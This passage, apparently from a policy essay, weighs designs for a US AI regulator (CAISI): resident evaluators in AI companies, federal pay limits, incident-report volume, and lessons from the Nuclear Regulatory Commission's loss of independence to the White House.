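The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's own assessments of models. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they depend on the government's money rather than developers'. The Defense Department would choose them, and after its dispute with Anthropic, a developer might doubt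 that they were neutral.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC has resident inspectors at nuclear plants. FAA head Bryan Bedford also wants government staff deeper inside Boeing's factories instead of "signing off at the end", according to Airways.

Keeping one evaluator on duty at all hours in each of five companies would take about 30 people and cost just over $10 million a year, which is CAISI's entire appropriation. Evaluators who worked only office hours would cost much less, but AI agents also run at night. Evaluators would rely on the company's staff for explanations and might come to accept its habits as normal, and some would hope for a job there. The agency could move them between companies and bar them from joining one for a year or two after they leave, though the bar would make the posts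 harder to fill.

### Paying what the industry pays

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that government struggles to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants experts to come for "tours of duty". IFP based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and thinks senior researchers would need higher pay. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay above the scale.

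In July 2024, Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) powers to hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. Two years later, the NRC had used only the bonus power, giving 18 people a total of $335,000, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. Officials said they had to complete a reorganization and a tool for working out which staff they needed before using the other powers. The agency had a net loss of about 500 staff over that period, mostly through voluntary retirement.

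Higher pay would also do little to reduce leadership turnover. CAISI's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. Experts on short appointments also bring a conflict of interest, because they may have to investigate a company they have just left or hope to join.

### Sharing the blame and handling reports

If an agency dictates a procedure that fails, the developer can say it did what it was told, so officials have a reason to play down the failure. A developer might also stop looking for dangers that the agency has not mentioned. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that decades of cautious regulation have left many nuclear companies without the habits or training to analyse risks themselves. That may be too harsh on an industry that set up its own inspection body after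 Three Mile Island, but the incentive to leave risk analysis to the regulator is real.

Orders that specify a result would leave more of the responsibility with the developer. Having somebody outside the agency investigate failures would also help. Current AI policy instead concentrates authority in the director of the National Security Agency, who both sets the classified standard for "covered frontier models" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake.

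Too many reports could leave the agency no time for investigations. In the earlier example, the developer that claimed perfect safeguards would have to report 100 incidents a day. Spending an hour on each would take officials 36,500 hours a year, or about 25 full-time staff for a single company. The agency could use AI to sort the reports, or ask for a monthly summary of minor incidents and an immediate call about serious ones, but it would then have to define "serious". The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents it covers.

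### The NRC since 2025

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1970s so that the officials who regulate nuclear power would not also promote it. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes how the White House has brought the agency under its control. Since February 2025, the White House has reviewed the NRC's significant draft rules, and the president settles any disagreement between them. Executive Order 14300, signed that May, directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions. Energy Department officials now sit on a board that steers the changes.

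On 13 June 2025 the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to tell him his position was terminated. No NRC commissioner had been fired since the agency opened in 1975, according to the news site NOTUS. Hanson said he was fired without cause. A White House spokeswoman replied that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", as quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* a year later, future commissioners will have no legal protection against being fired without cause.

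The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency is still independent. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that he also thinks regulators must license reactors faster because demand for power is growing. In October 2026 the NRC let applicants reuse safety data from Energy Department and Pentagon projects but promised to keep reviewing each application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

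Three current officials, however, told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. They spoke anonymously, and Camacho does not identify a safety order that the agency withheld under pressure. But a commissioner who wanted to impose an expensive repair now has to consider that the president wants reactors built quickly and can dismiss commissioners who slow construction.

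### Who would control an AI regulator

CAISI never had the NRC's independence, and it has recently moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and supporters think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money.

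CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials in June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop. Not publishing would seriously hamper an agency that issued corrective orders, because outsiders could not check its reasons, just as they could not check the reasons for the June order against Anthropic.

Congress could require the agency to publish its engineers' assessment with every order, leaving out details that would help attackers. This would make it harder to issue an order for political reasons, and a developer could use the assessment in court. Publication would not help if the White House had quietly stopped an order, because there would be nothing to publish or challenge. To cover that case, Congress could require the agency to answer its investigators' recommendations in writing, including any it rejects,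 as the Department of Transportation must answer the safety board's.
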